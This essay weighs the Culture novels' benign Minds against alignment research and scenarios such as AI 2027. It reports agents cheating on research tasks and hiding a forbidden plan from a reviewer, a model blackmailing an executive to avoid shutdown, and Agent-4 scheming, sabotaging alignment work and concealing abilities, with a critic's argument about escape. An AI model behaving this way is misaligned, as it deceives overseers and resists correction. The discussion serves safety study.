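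Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents just resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Some built training material that imitated the test, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating, and the researchers admit that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could share their blind spots, as Minds that police one another might.

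Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make the main case against relying on this kind of work. They worry that if each generation of AI helps people align the next, honest machines and careful people could together produce research that looks convincing but contains a mistake none of them can see. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, so a persuasive error there is hard to tell from a real result. People would then switch on the next system, wrongly confident that it was safe. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that the AI sabotages the research, and the possibility that nobody finds a solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed.

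Chen and colleagues largely accept this. They picked faults that existing tests can measure, partly because such work is safer to hand over. They say their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive a long round of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Growing up on human writing

Banks's claim that AIs take after their makers is easier to compare with real systems, because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about AI. If most writing about AI shows machines deceiving people and seizing power, a model might learn that AIs behave this way, and then do the same when a developer tells it that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Novels, films and even warnings about dangerous AI can therefore help make an AI dangerous or safe.

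To test this, they trained several modest-sized models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI and hostile non-human intelligences, such as the computer HAL 9000, which took out about 9 per cent of the text. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total. One model's invented documents showed AIs behaving badly in difficult situations, and the other's showed AIs behaving well.

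Each model then faced thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the aims its developers have written down, or secretly loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to follow the developers'. This is close to the persistence question in the form of a multiple-choice test. The figures are the percentages of bad choices:

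| Text about AI in training | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios they didn't cover | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad AIs added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good AIs added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and they did more than simply removing what people had written about AI. They also worked in scenarios that the invented documents hadn't covered, and the effect survived post-training. (For the last column, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

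Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad examples made better choices after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to identify and correct in later training. When they added the same kind of material only near the end of pretraining, it did lasting harm, and the models made bad choices about 42 or 43 per cent of the time even after post-training. A frightening story about AI may therefore do harm or even some good, depending on when in training a model sees it.

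This is good evidence that what people write about machines affects the machines. But the tests are simple, the models are small by today's standards, and a model that chooses the right answer in a quiz may still behave badly. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, and their post-training left out reinforcement learning. They also found that the good documents did nothing to protect a model from emergent misalignment.

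The result also complicates Banks's idea that machines take after the way their makers live, because these models took after what people had written about AIs. A gentle civilisation that liked stories about murderous robots could therefore build machines less gentle than itself.

#### Whether stories help

Most of Tice's invented documents resembled short articles, dense with information about what an AI did and why. The group also rewrote more than 5,000 out-of-copyright stories to include a kind AI. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, gets a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. A second set of nearly 29,000 stories featured a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets did far worse than the articles. The second helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was the being in the stories, so the model had learned something about the character but didn't apply it to AI assistants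 in general.

Tice and colleagues offer several explanations. Most of a long story is about plot, scenery and other people, and the kind AI often wasn't the main character. The articles also resembled the test much more closely than the stories did. Perhaps the models were too small to generalize from an AI's polite behavior on a raft to a decision about shutdown.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, got better results with fiction. They work at Anthropic and were trying to explain a failure in its Claude models. In a test scenario, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training hadn't covered situations like this one, so Claude treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such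 a story would do. They thought it had most likely learned this from science fiction. In a related test, they also found that Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

Part of their remedy was to supply better stories. They had AI models write fiction about AIs acting in line with Claude's constitution. These stories didn't mention blackmail, but training on them, together with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another comparison, they added about 12,000 stories to an existing set of documents, and blackmail and similar misconduct fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary awkward conversations, and narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm. The researchers aren't sure this emphasis on mental health was necessary, and think any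 stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

In the same study, models learned more from examples that gave reasons than from examples of good conduct alone. Training on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave, in scenarios very similar to the test, lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A small set of conversations in which the AI advised a person on an ethical problem worked equally well, even though the person, not the AI, faced the temptation. This gives some support to the hope that good traits occur together. The Culture's lifelong lessons about other people's suffering likewise teach reasons rather than a list of forbidden acts.

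Kutasov and colleagues studied their employer's product, largely with their employer's tests, and they ask other laboratories to repeat the work. They say they can't rule out dangerous behaviour that their tests don't cover, and that aligning superintelligent models remains an unsolved problem.

None of these studies tested Banks's novels. Text about the Minds is presumably in the training data of large models, but there can't be much of it. Nine novels of perhaps 150,000 words each would come to about two million tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process), while the smaller of Anthropic's story collections had 14 million. The Minds also wouldn't be ideal examples, since a model that imitated the schemers in *Excession* would do badly on tests that penalize deceiving overseers.

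#### How easily later training undoes it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's good upbringing lasts once it is trained for a job. In their setting, an AI sends out trading ships and can choose each crew either by a charter of egalitarian rules or by which crew makes the most money. The researchers trained a large open model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of the job in which the charter and the money always favoured the same crew. When the two later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

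Then they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, about 2 per cent, changed to clearly favour profit. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and did so less often as the cost of following it rose. A few examples could also weaken training that favoured profit. A model trained that way chose the most profitable crew 92 per cent of the time, but only 46 per cent after a similarly small set of examples that favoured the charter.

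The change did not show in conversation. The model that followed the charter and the one that had mostly abandoned it gave answers showing equal knowledge of the rules, and both stated a preference for following rules over making money. Reinforcement learning also weakened the upbringing, even without contrary examples. Some models quoted the charter word for word while reasoning about a voyage, then chose the profitable crew. These results suggest that asking a machine about its values is not a reliable way to settle the checking question.

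Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would apply rules that it had read about but never practised. The fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the other two raised one model's rate of following them from 19 to 53 per cent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 per cent. Both models improved substantially, but neither followed the two clauses reliably. The researchers caution that their training was much simpler than leading companies' training, and that those companies don't publish enough for anyone to compare the two.

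These results differ from Anthropic's, where the benefits of stories and documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the later training differed too. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded their models for harmless behaviour, so the later lessons agreed with the earlier ones. They don't claim that their methods would help if the rewards encouraged cheating. In the trading experiment, a few of the later lessons contradicted the earlier ones, or the reward failed to favour the charter. The effects of early training seem to last well when later training supports them, but can fade quickly otherwise. Habits learned in the main pretraining stage may be more durable. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites earlier work in which behaviour from that stage held up much better than behaviour from fine-tuning. But that would preserve the bad habits in human writing along with the good ones.

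### How far the three reasons hold up

These experiments weaken the idea that intelligence brings good values. More capable models do agree with each other more, and mostly disfavor coercion, but they learned from much of the same material, and some of what they agree on is unpleasant. The results give developers no reason to assume that a model will be kind because it is clever. The evidence doesn't refute the claim that far greater minds would converge on moral values, because every model in these studies learned its values from people and can't show what an intelligence would come to value by itself.

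Experiments give limited support to Banks's claim about design. Machines can already correct other machines' faults, cheaply and sometimes better than people managed in a day, as long as somebody has defined the fault and can measure it. This makes it more believable that the Minds could keep their descendants decent once they were decent themselves. It doesn't explain how the first Mind became decent, and if subliminal learning proves general, the designers may also pass on traits they don't know they have.

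The experiments most support upbringing as an explanation, since what a model reads about AI clearly affects how it behaves. Banks was roughly right that AIs take on something of their makers, but he was too confident that they always keep it. A few contrary examples were enough to make an egalitarian AI dispatcher seek profit while still praising equality. Besides having good character and giving the machine good books, the Culture's founders would have had to make sure that nothing in its later training, including the work they built it to do, rewarded it for behaving differently.

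## Taking a story's ending as a goal

The Culture novels show none of that training, because they begin thousands of years after somebody must have done it. Anyone who names the Culture as a goal therefore has a detailed picture of the result but no account of how to reach it. The picture may still be useful, just as an architect's drawing lets clients reject a house before anyone orders bricks. The comparison is limited, though, because an architect already knows that builders can put up a house, and nobody knows whether the Minds can be built.

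### What a picture is good for

BorisTheBrave goes on to call the Culture a dystopia, but he first agrees with the people who want more fiction like it. He thinks AI could do enormous good, and that "beacons lit into the future" might help bring this about. One reader replied that many new space operas were too close to current bad news, and was grateful to Banks for showing that people can still imagine a large and humane future.

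This is partly an argument about morale. A young researcher who believes that every path leads to disaster might reasonably work on something else. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), writes that fear motivates people, but they also need something to fight for that would leave everyone better off. He thinks a concrete description helps the discussion more than a heavily hedged one, even if most of its details turn out wrong. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* argues that people who warn of AI's risks tend to mention the benefits in vague phrases like "curing disease", so their readers never learn why anyone should accept the risks.

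The best reason to picture a goal is probably that people can find its faults while they can still change it. BorisTheBrave noticed that people in the Culture, a society others said they wanted, live rather like pets. Yudkowsky used the novels to work out that he wouldn't want Minds around even if he could trust them, and Bostrom's solved world raises similar doubts about what people would do all day. Nobody had to know how the machines were built to raise these doubts. If BorisTheBrave is right that the Culture's values are locked in, its citizens would discover the same faults too late to fix them.

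A defender of Banks could add that it's unfair to demand a route to the Culture. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive its own technology. "To ask in advance for a complete recipe would be unreasonable," von Neumann wrote. He thought people could specify only the qualities they would need: patience, flexibility and intelligence. Critics of Banks can accept this, since they would welcome even part of a recipe. Nielsen wants to know how to get the benefits of technology while also supplying enough safety, and a picture of the benefits helps only with the first part. He also points out that a perfectly obedient AI could do terrible damage in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult, so a route to the Culture would have to solve that problem as well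 as alignment.

Two literary scholars, Boucher and McAvan (2026), worry that the Culture series serves the interests of the technology executives who praise it. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* collects examples of this praise. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after AI has matched human abilities in general. Musk named his family office after the novel *Excession*. Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels give such people a convenient way to talk about benevolent AI, while making it seem normal for superintelligences to govern without politics. They quote the journalist Timothy Cross, who called the series "a reassuring tonic" for self-doubting tech lords, since the Culture has fulfilled the promise of AI and avoided its pitfalls.

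Boucher and McAvan say that the books don't determine what the executives do. Their evidence is mostly about what executives say, and an executive may like to mention a good novel in interviews even if the company would have built the same AI without it.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) makes the best-known argument against reasoning from stories, aimed mainly at frightening ones. When he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they began by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argues that this is a mistake even when nobody thinks the stories are true. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a story.

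He begins with the difference between storytelling and forecasting. Bostrom had pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning. Such an ending may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A careful viewer could try to correct for this by assuming the real future will be less exciting.

That correction isn't enough, according to Yudkowsky, because a story can't express uncertainty. He illustrates this with a parody in which a man creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying the only weapon that works against the monsters. The weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. An honest forecaster has to think like this, but a novelist has to choose one weapon to write the scene.

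Every such choice makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a future has ten features, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance of getting all ten is about 11 per cent. Yudkowsky adds that people then give the collection a short name, which makes it seem like a single thing. "The Culture" is such a name for kind Minds, the end of money, the absence of laws, very long lives and much more. Nothing guarantees that these would arrive together.

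He then tries to measure how much thinking a story lets people skip. He counts evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a possibility. If it takes 100 bits to pick out one detailed future, that future starts as one possibility among 2 to the power of 100, a number with 31 digits. After 98 bits, the odds against it would be only about four to one, and seven more bits would make them 32 to one in its favour. Nearly all the work therefore goes into finding the few futures that deserve serious attention. Someone who opens the discussion by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work.

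The story also determines what people argue about. *The Matrix* makes them think of a long war between humans and machines, so they ask who would win and don't consider a superintelligence that wins at once. Yudkowsky says they also forget that AIs could have many different kinds of mind, and that the future depends on its initial conditions. The Culture novels distract readers too, though more pleasantly, by making them ask whether people would be bored in the Culture or whether it's degrading to live as a Mind's guest. Those are good questions, but they arise only if the machines have already turned out well, and Banks left out the initial conditions that led to that.

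When Yudkowsky asks people to suppose that somebody builds a very clever AI, they object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He thinks they are treating the film as a historical case from another planet much like Earth. He doesn't claim that audiences mistake films for prophecies, and nobody who had seen the film hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when its nuclear war was due.

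Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has very advanced technology but doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky objected indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real. All he could properly say was that Vinge chose to write Blumenthal that way, for reasons that might or might not include a forecast. Likewise, the Minds are kind because Banks chose to write them that way, and his reasons might or might not have included a forecast.

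He thinks the worst harm is that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations. He offers no experiment to show that films distort people's judgement as much as he thinks, so that claim is plausible but unproven.

The argument works very well against using stories as forecasts, but it's less clear that it works against using them as goals. A person who says they'd love to live in the Culture isn't predicting anything. To judge whether a life would be worth living, they need a good description of it more than an estimate of how likely it is. Yudkowsky himself judged the Culture this way a year later, in *Amputation of Destiny*.

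But taking the ending as a goal doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because Banks also invented the citizens' happiness. Readers can decide whether the life he describes appeals to them, but they can't check whether people living it would be as content as he says. And anyone who adds that building superintelligence is the way to reach that goal is making a forecast.

### Who wins the game of Azad

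Amodei's essay uses a Culture novel to support a claim about the real world. Most of the essay describes what powerful AI might achieve within five to ten years, including the defeat of most diseases and a revival of liberal democracy. Near the end he turns to *The Player of Games*, in which the Empire of Azad chooses its rulers by a game so complex that, as Amodei puts it, a player's strategy tends to reflect their political and philosophical outlook. Gurgeh, a visitor from the Culture, beats the emperor. Amodei concludes that the Culture's values "represent a winning strategy" even in a game designed by a ruthless society.

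Gurgeh won because Banks decided he would. Banks could have kept the same board and rules and let the emperor win, and no reader could have shown he was wrong, because nobody can play Azad. Banks also decided that the game reveals a player's values, so he supplied both the test and the result. By contrast, around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of a game in which a computer program could gain by betraying its opponent. Other people wrote the programs and Axelrod didn't choose the winner, so when a simple cooperative program came first, the result was evidence that cooperation could win that game.

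The match isn't a clean test even within the story. Walter (2015) explains that the empire in *The Player of Games* covers only a few hundred star systems, and that the game keeps it stable by giving power to its most competitive and ruthless people. The Culture can choose a player from thirty trillion citizens, and a drone's blackmail helped it get Gurgeh. His victory could show that kindness wins, or that a very large and clever civilisation can find an extremely good player.

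An author's choice of winner shows what the author found believable, or wanted readers to believe. It can also suggest a reason one side might win, which readers can look for in real cases. Amodei then gives his own reason, which doesn't depend on the novel.

Amodei argues that the Culture's values win because they are the sum of many small decisions that are hard to argue with. Most people agree that children shouldn't die of a disease that doctors could prevent. It's a short step from there to saying that everyone's children deserve the same protection, and another to saying that people should work together to provide it. Similar steps lead from the feeling that nobody should hurt others needlessly to the idea that punishments should be consistent. Amodei thinks such intuitions add up over time in a way that destructive impulses often don't, and eventually lead to the rule of law and democracy,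 "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". In the essay, AI only speeds up a movement that he thinks humanity had already begun. Boucher and McAvan instead report him as saying that the values win because the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence.

Even for Amodei, this can't be the whole story. Earlier in the same essay, he writes that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace, and that their triumph is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He mentions the two world wars, which followed a period when people thought they had put war behind them. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for AI, delay its rivals' access to chips, and gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that join. Under that plan, the better values win because their supporters got the better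 machines first, an advantage that has also brought victory to emperors.

His argument is also about human beings, who already feel that children shouldn't die. The essay doesn't explain why a machine would feel this. Amodei assumes alignment, as Banks did. He notes that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and adds in parentheses that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks".

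He says so openly. The essay describes a world "if everything goes right", and near the end he writes that he doesn't know whether that world is realistic. He and his company usually talk more about risks because he thinks market forces will probably deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. By his own reasoning, someone deciding how to spend the next year would usually do more good by working on how to reach that world than by improving the description of it.

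Amodei also anticipated the complaint about fiction. He says early on that science-fiction talk brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable, and he admits in a footnote that citing Banks breaks his own rule. He defends the citation by saying that science fiction is one of the few places where anyone runs large thought experiments about the future. That is fair, but a thought experiment can only show what follows from its assumptions, and Banks assumed the Culture's success.

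In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel to his earlier essay. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She answers, "How did you do it?", meaning how the aliens got through their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes we had their answer. He describes his earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had reached adulthood, "where the risks had been addressed". The Culture is such a civilisation, and its critics have for years asked Banks how it became one.

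The sequel weakens the charge that an attractive picture of the future makes people forget about how to get there. Amodei spends much of it on what could go wrong, including the possibility that AIs turn out to have strange or destructive motives, and he compares training an AI to growing something rather than building it. But he was already running a company that studied these risks when he wrote about the benefits. Someone who knows only the earlier essay, or only the novels, may be less aware of them.

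### Whether anyone gets to choose

Amodei thinks good values tend to win in the long run. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi is much less confident that what wins will be what anybody wanted. He cites the Culture novels as an example of how people discuss the future by asking which values should guide it. People usually treat human extinction or an AI takeover as the alternative to choosing a future. Assadi adds a third possibility, an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

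Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

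If Assadi is right about farming, a way of life can win without being better to live in. That is a serious problem for anyone who takes comfort in Gurgeh's victory. Assadi also imagines a future economy of digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Those that worked hardest would multiply fastest, and over time their goals could change into something their human predecessors would have hated. In an extreme version that he takes from Bostrom, the minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. This could happen even if nobody wanted a bad future and everyone involved had read *The Player of Games*.

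Assadi describes three conditions that could stop this. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but harmful. Separate powers could ban them through strong agreements. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. He argues that without any of the three, it's hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future. If so, multiplying the chances that each condition fails gives a minimum estimate of the danger. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there's a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance of no strong agreements if there isn't one, and a 70 per cent chance that defence doesn't have the advantage if both of those fail. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent would require lowering all three figures to about 20 per cent, or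 near certainty that one of the conditions will hold. Assadi wants to show how many confident beliefs a person needs before they can dismiss the problem, and he doesn't defend any particular figure.

He also gives some of the evidence for the other side. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, though it is generally safer and using more of it could make them more competitive. So it seems societies can do what they prefer, at least for a while, even when this makes them less competitive. He suspects that this freedom depends on modern wealth and on technology changing too fast for competition to eliminate the losers.

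Banks's self-sufficient space habitats nearly meet the third condition, since the people in them could ignore much outside pressure. The Minds might then keep the society from drifting. Assadi thinks advanced AI could do this for a real civilisation, because it needn't die and people might be able to reset it if its goals began to change. He would count this as humanity choosing its future only if some group of humans had decided the AIs' goals. Whether the Culture qualifies therefore depends on where the Minds' goals came from.

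A shared picture of the future might help people reach the point of choosing. Assadi considers whether coordination would become easier if people's preferences converged, and they could perhaps converge on a future that most of them admire. But that picture could also make matters worse if several companies admired it and each wanted to get there first.

### Imagining the grade and imagining the studying

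Pham and Taylor tested a small version of the question in a 1999 experiment with first-year college students. For a few minutes on each of the five to seven days before a midterm exam, some students imagined the process of doing well (good study habits), some imagined the outcome (a good grade), and some imagined both. A control group only kept track of their studying. The students who imagined the process studied more effectively and got better grades, and Pham and Taylor traced the better grades to better planning and less anxiety.

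According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers expected that imagining success might "hype" people, leaving them excited and motivated without making them do much. They expected that imagining the steps would help people plan and start earlier. *Envisioning the Future* (2014) describes how imagining an event can bring on the feelings that go with it and change a person's heart rate. A student who pictures the top grade may therefore enjoy some of the reward before studying.

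Later results are less clear-cut. In another experiment, students about to write an essay did better on the topic they expected if they had first imagined either the finished essay or the work of preparing it. There was some evidence that only imagining the work helped them plan. So imagining an outcome can help, though it seems to be a poor substitute for a plan.

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen (2012) distinguishes expectations, which are judgements about how likely something is, from fantasies, which are images that may be unrelated to that likelihood. Her theory also distinguishes "indulging", in which people imagine only the happy outcome, from "mental contrasting", in which they imagine the outcome and then the obstacles in the way. According to the summary in *On the Dangers of Overthinking* (Clayton McClure, Cole and Barzykowski, 2025), contrasting brings people's commitment and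 performance into line with their chances of success, so they try harder for what they can probably get and become more selective about the rest.

Clayton McClure and colleagues looked for this pattern among psychology students at a Polish university. About three weeks before an exam, 73 students wrote freely about their hopes for it. The researchers sorted the answers by type, then compared 29 students who had indulged with 32 who had contrasted. The two groups' grades didn't differ significantly, and the contrasters' expectations matched their grades no better than the indulgers' did. The researchers had also predicted that contrasters would benefit if their minds often wandered to the exam, but these students got especially low grades, possibly because they dwelt on what might go wrong. Earlier work from York St John University, where two of the researchers are based, had found the opposite.

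This was a small study, and the researchers didn't assign students to a way of thinking, so it can't overturn the experiments. But it is a reason not to treat imagining the obstacles as a proven method. Someone who thinks constantly about how AI could go wrong may also work less well.

It's hard to generalize from these students to a research field. The students already knew how to study, so they could picture themselves doing it. Nobody can picture the steps to a trustworthy superintelligence that way, because nobody knows what they are. The students had also already enrolled, whereas a hopeful novel might help AI safety by persuading someone to join the field, even if it didn't make them better at the work. A field can also divide its labour, with some people describing the goal while others look for obstacles. Finally, one company's daydream about superintelligence might make other companies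 hurry, whereas one student's daydream about a grade doesn't make the rest of the class hurry.

Oettingen's distinction between fantasies and expectations is probably the most useful idea here. A person can love the Culture and still think it very unlikely, as Banks did. The love becomes a problem when it makes the Culture seem more likely. Fiction could come closer to Pham and Taylor's process exercise by showing people struggling to make an AI trustworthy, though a novelist would have to guess at the steps like everyone else.

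## Stories that do describe how AI was made safe

Other writers have guessed at those steps. Their attempts show what critics would get from a story that supplied the missing history, and which parts of it readers would still have to take on trust.

### A contest that asked for the route

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, invited people to describe a good world in 2045. The rules of its *Worldbuilding competition* required that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China had to have kept an uneasy balance of power, with no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world couldn't be a dystopia.

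Entrants had to work out how their world of 2045 came about. The announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, asked for at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year from 2022. Entries covering fewer than 23 years were at a disadvantage, and the organisers disqualified any covering fewer than ten. Entrants also wrote two short stories about a day in 2045 and answered several questions. One question was how the entrant's world had kept AGI safe and controlled, "at least so far", given that AGI had existed for years and humans were still alive.

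This is almost exactly the question critics want to ask Banks, and the words "at least so far" raise the persistence question too. But entrants had fewer than 250 words for their answer, compared with 1,500 to 2,000 for the two stories. The rules also required that the safety method had worked, so an entrant could propose a weak method and still describe a 2045 in which everybody was alive.

One entrant, Mako, proposed radical transparency in his entry, *To Light*. According to podcast notes by the Future of Life Institute, he imagines tests that could reveal an AI system's true intentions and expectations before anyone releases it. A working test would answer the checking question, but researchers don't yet know how to build one that a machine couldn't pass by pretending. Mako therefore still relies on an assumption, but it is more useful than Banks's because people could try to invent such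 a test.

A team of seven academics built the world of *Core Central*, which won a second prize, around one central AGI system. The Future of Life Institute asks in its notes whether such a system would lead beyond nation states. A single system would avoid the competition between machines that, in Assadi's account, could gradually change their goals. It would also have no peers to correct it, whereas the Culture depends heavily on peers.

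The Future of Life Institute later made a podcast series about eight winning entries, without endorsing any of them. The contest had required entrants to explain how their worlds came about, and the series covered their solutions. But in the trailer, the institute asked listeners, "is this a world you'd want to live in?" It is much easier to have an opinion about that than about how to reach such a world.

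### How AI 2027 reaches a trustworthy machine

Forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues made a far more detailed attempt in *AI 2027* (April 2025). It describes the next few years almost month by month, through an invented American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. They wrote each period by asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. They finished a disastrous ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one that branches off from the same point.

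The trouble starts with Agent-4, a model that does much of OpenBrain's research. Its training mostly rewarded success at long, difficult tasks. Only a small part concerned honesty, and outside a narrow range of checkable claims, that part rewarded answers that merely looked honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to keep doing research and gain influence, and it cares about people's preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects. It plans to design a successor that serves Agent-4 while appearing to follow the company's rules. Banks never described how a Mind got its character in this much detail.

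A weaker model, Agent-3, finds the first clue when it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and they do better at some alignment research, as though Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain then stops Agent-4's half a million copies from sharing a memory, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside experts. They take frozen copies of the model from different weeks, keep them apart, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies can't coordinate their stories, and their contradictory lies show that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and has been hiding this. The company shuts it down and starts again:

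1. Researchers build Safer-1, which has to reason in English. They don't train it to make its reasoning look nice. It is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, so it can't get far with them.
2. They try out different kinds of training and read the model's reasoning each time, to see which of the intended principles it has taken in.
3. They use what they have learned to train Safer-2, which has the right goals and which people can still read.
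4. They build Safer-3, a much more capable model that thinks in a form humans can't follow but Safer-2 can.
5. They continue in the same way, with each model overseeing a more capable one.

By April 2028, about six months after the vote, Safer-3 has designed a superintelligence called Safer-4.

This story answers the origin question. People learn how to give a machine good values by trial and error, on a model that can't hide its mistakes, and the values persist because each model checks the next. The story is weakest on how people can check the AIs. Humans can read Safer-1 and Safer-2, but after that they depend on reports from machines. AIs wrote most of the tests for Safer-4 and most of its safety case, the argument that it is safe to use. Some staff beg for more time, because if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't know until it's too late. Bowkis and colleagues worried about this situation,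 in which honest work by AIs might contain a mistake that nobody can see.

The same ending includes another superintelligence, the Chinese model DeepCent-2, which has given its makers extensive evidence that they can trust it. When American diplomats warn that it is probably misaligned, the Chinese have older models test it, and it passes. DeepCent-2 then secretly offers Safer-4 a deal, admitting that it doesn't care about China. The Americans have better grounds for confidence, since they could read the reasoning of Safer-4's predecessors. But by that summer both governments are relying on machines they can't understand and on tests run by other machines, while readers know which machine to trust because the narrator tells them.

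Even this success isn't much like the Culture. A tiny group of people controls the AIs at the end, and they have agreed to give DeepCent-2 a share of the resources in space.

### The authors' caveats and an outside critic

At the point where the endings separate, Kokotajlo and colleagues warn readers that the slower ending is not a recommendation and that they don't endorse many of the choices in it. They based the disaster on what seemed most plausible to them, and the slower ending on what they thought would most likely leave humans in control, given the same bad start. *AI 202X*, an alternative scenario on LessWrong, reprints another of their caveats, that the slower ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment.

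*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) makes the point more strongly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in a series that represents only the individual writers' views. The writer admires the scenario but considers the disaster its only realistic ending, and says the slower ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

Some of those miracles are political. The critic doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously, because people used to leading humans would ask for better oversight rather than a different kind of mind. If one country stopped and went back to an older model, its rival would overtake it. If both paused, people who opposed the pause would take the models to other countries and continue there.

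Other stories are technical. In one, researchers avoid training a model to make its reasoning look nice, but they still keep the models that seem safe and discard the rest. A critic warns that selecting this heavily amounts to the same mistake, since a model can pass by seeming safe.

The critic also thinks Agent-4 would have escaped before anyone caught it. In the scenario, it stays because OpenBrain will give it more responsibility as long as it appears aligned. But the critic argues that a real Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down. Experiments suggest that text about well-behaved AIs can improve a model's behaviour, but a detailed story about how people caught a bad AI could also show a model which clues gave that AI away.

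*AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The team's earlier *AI 2027* wasn't meant as a recommendation. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce the plan in a video, say that the two countries strike a verifiable deal and then spend a cautious decade solving alignment, while keeping the whole process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would force AI laboratories to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries.

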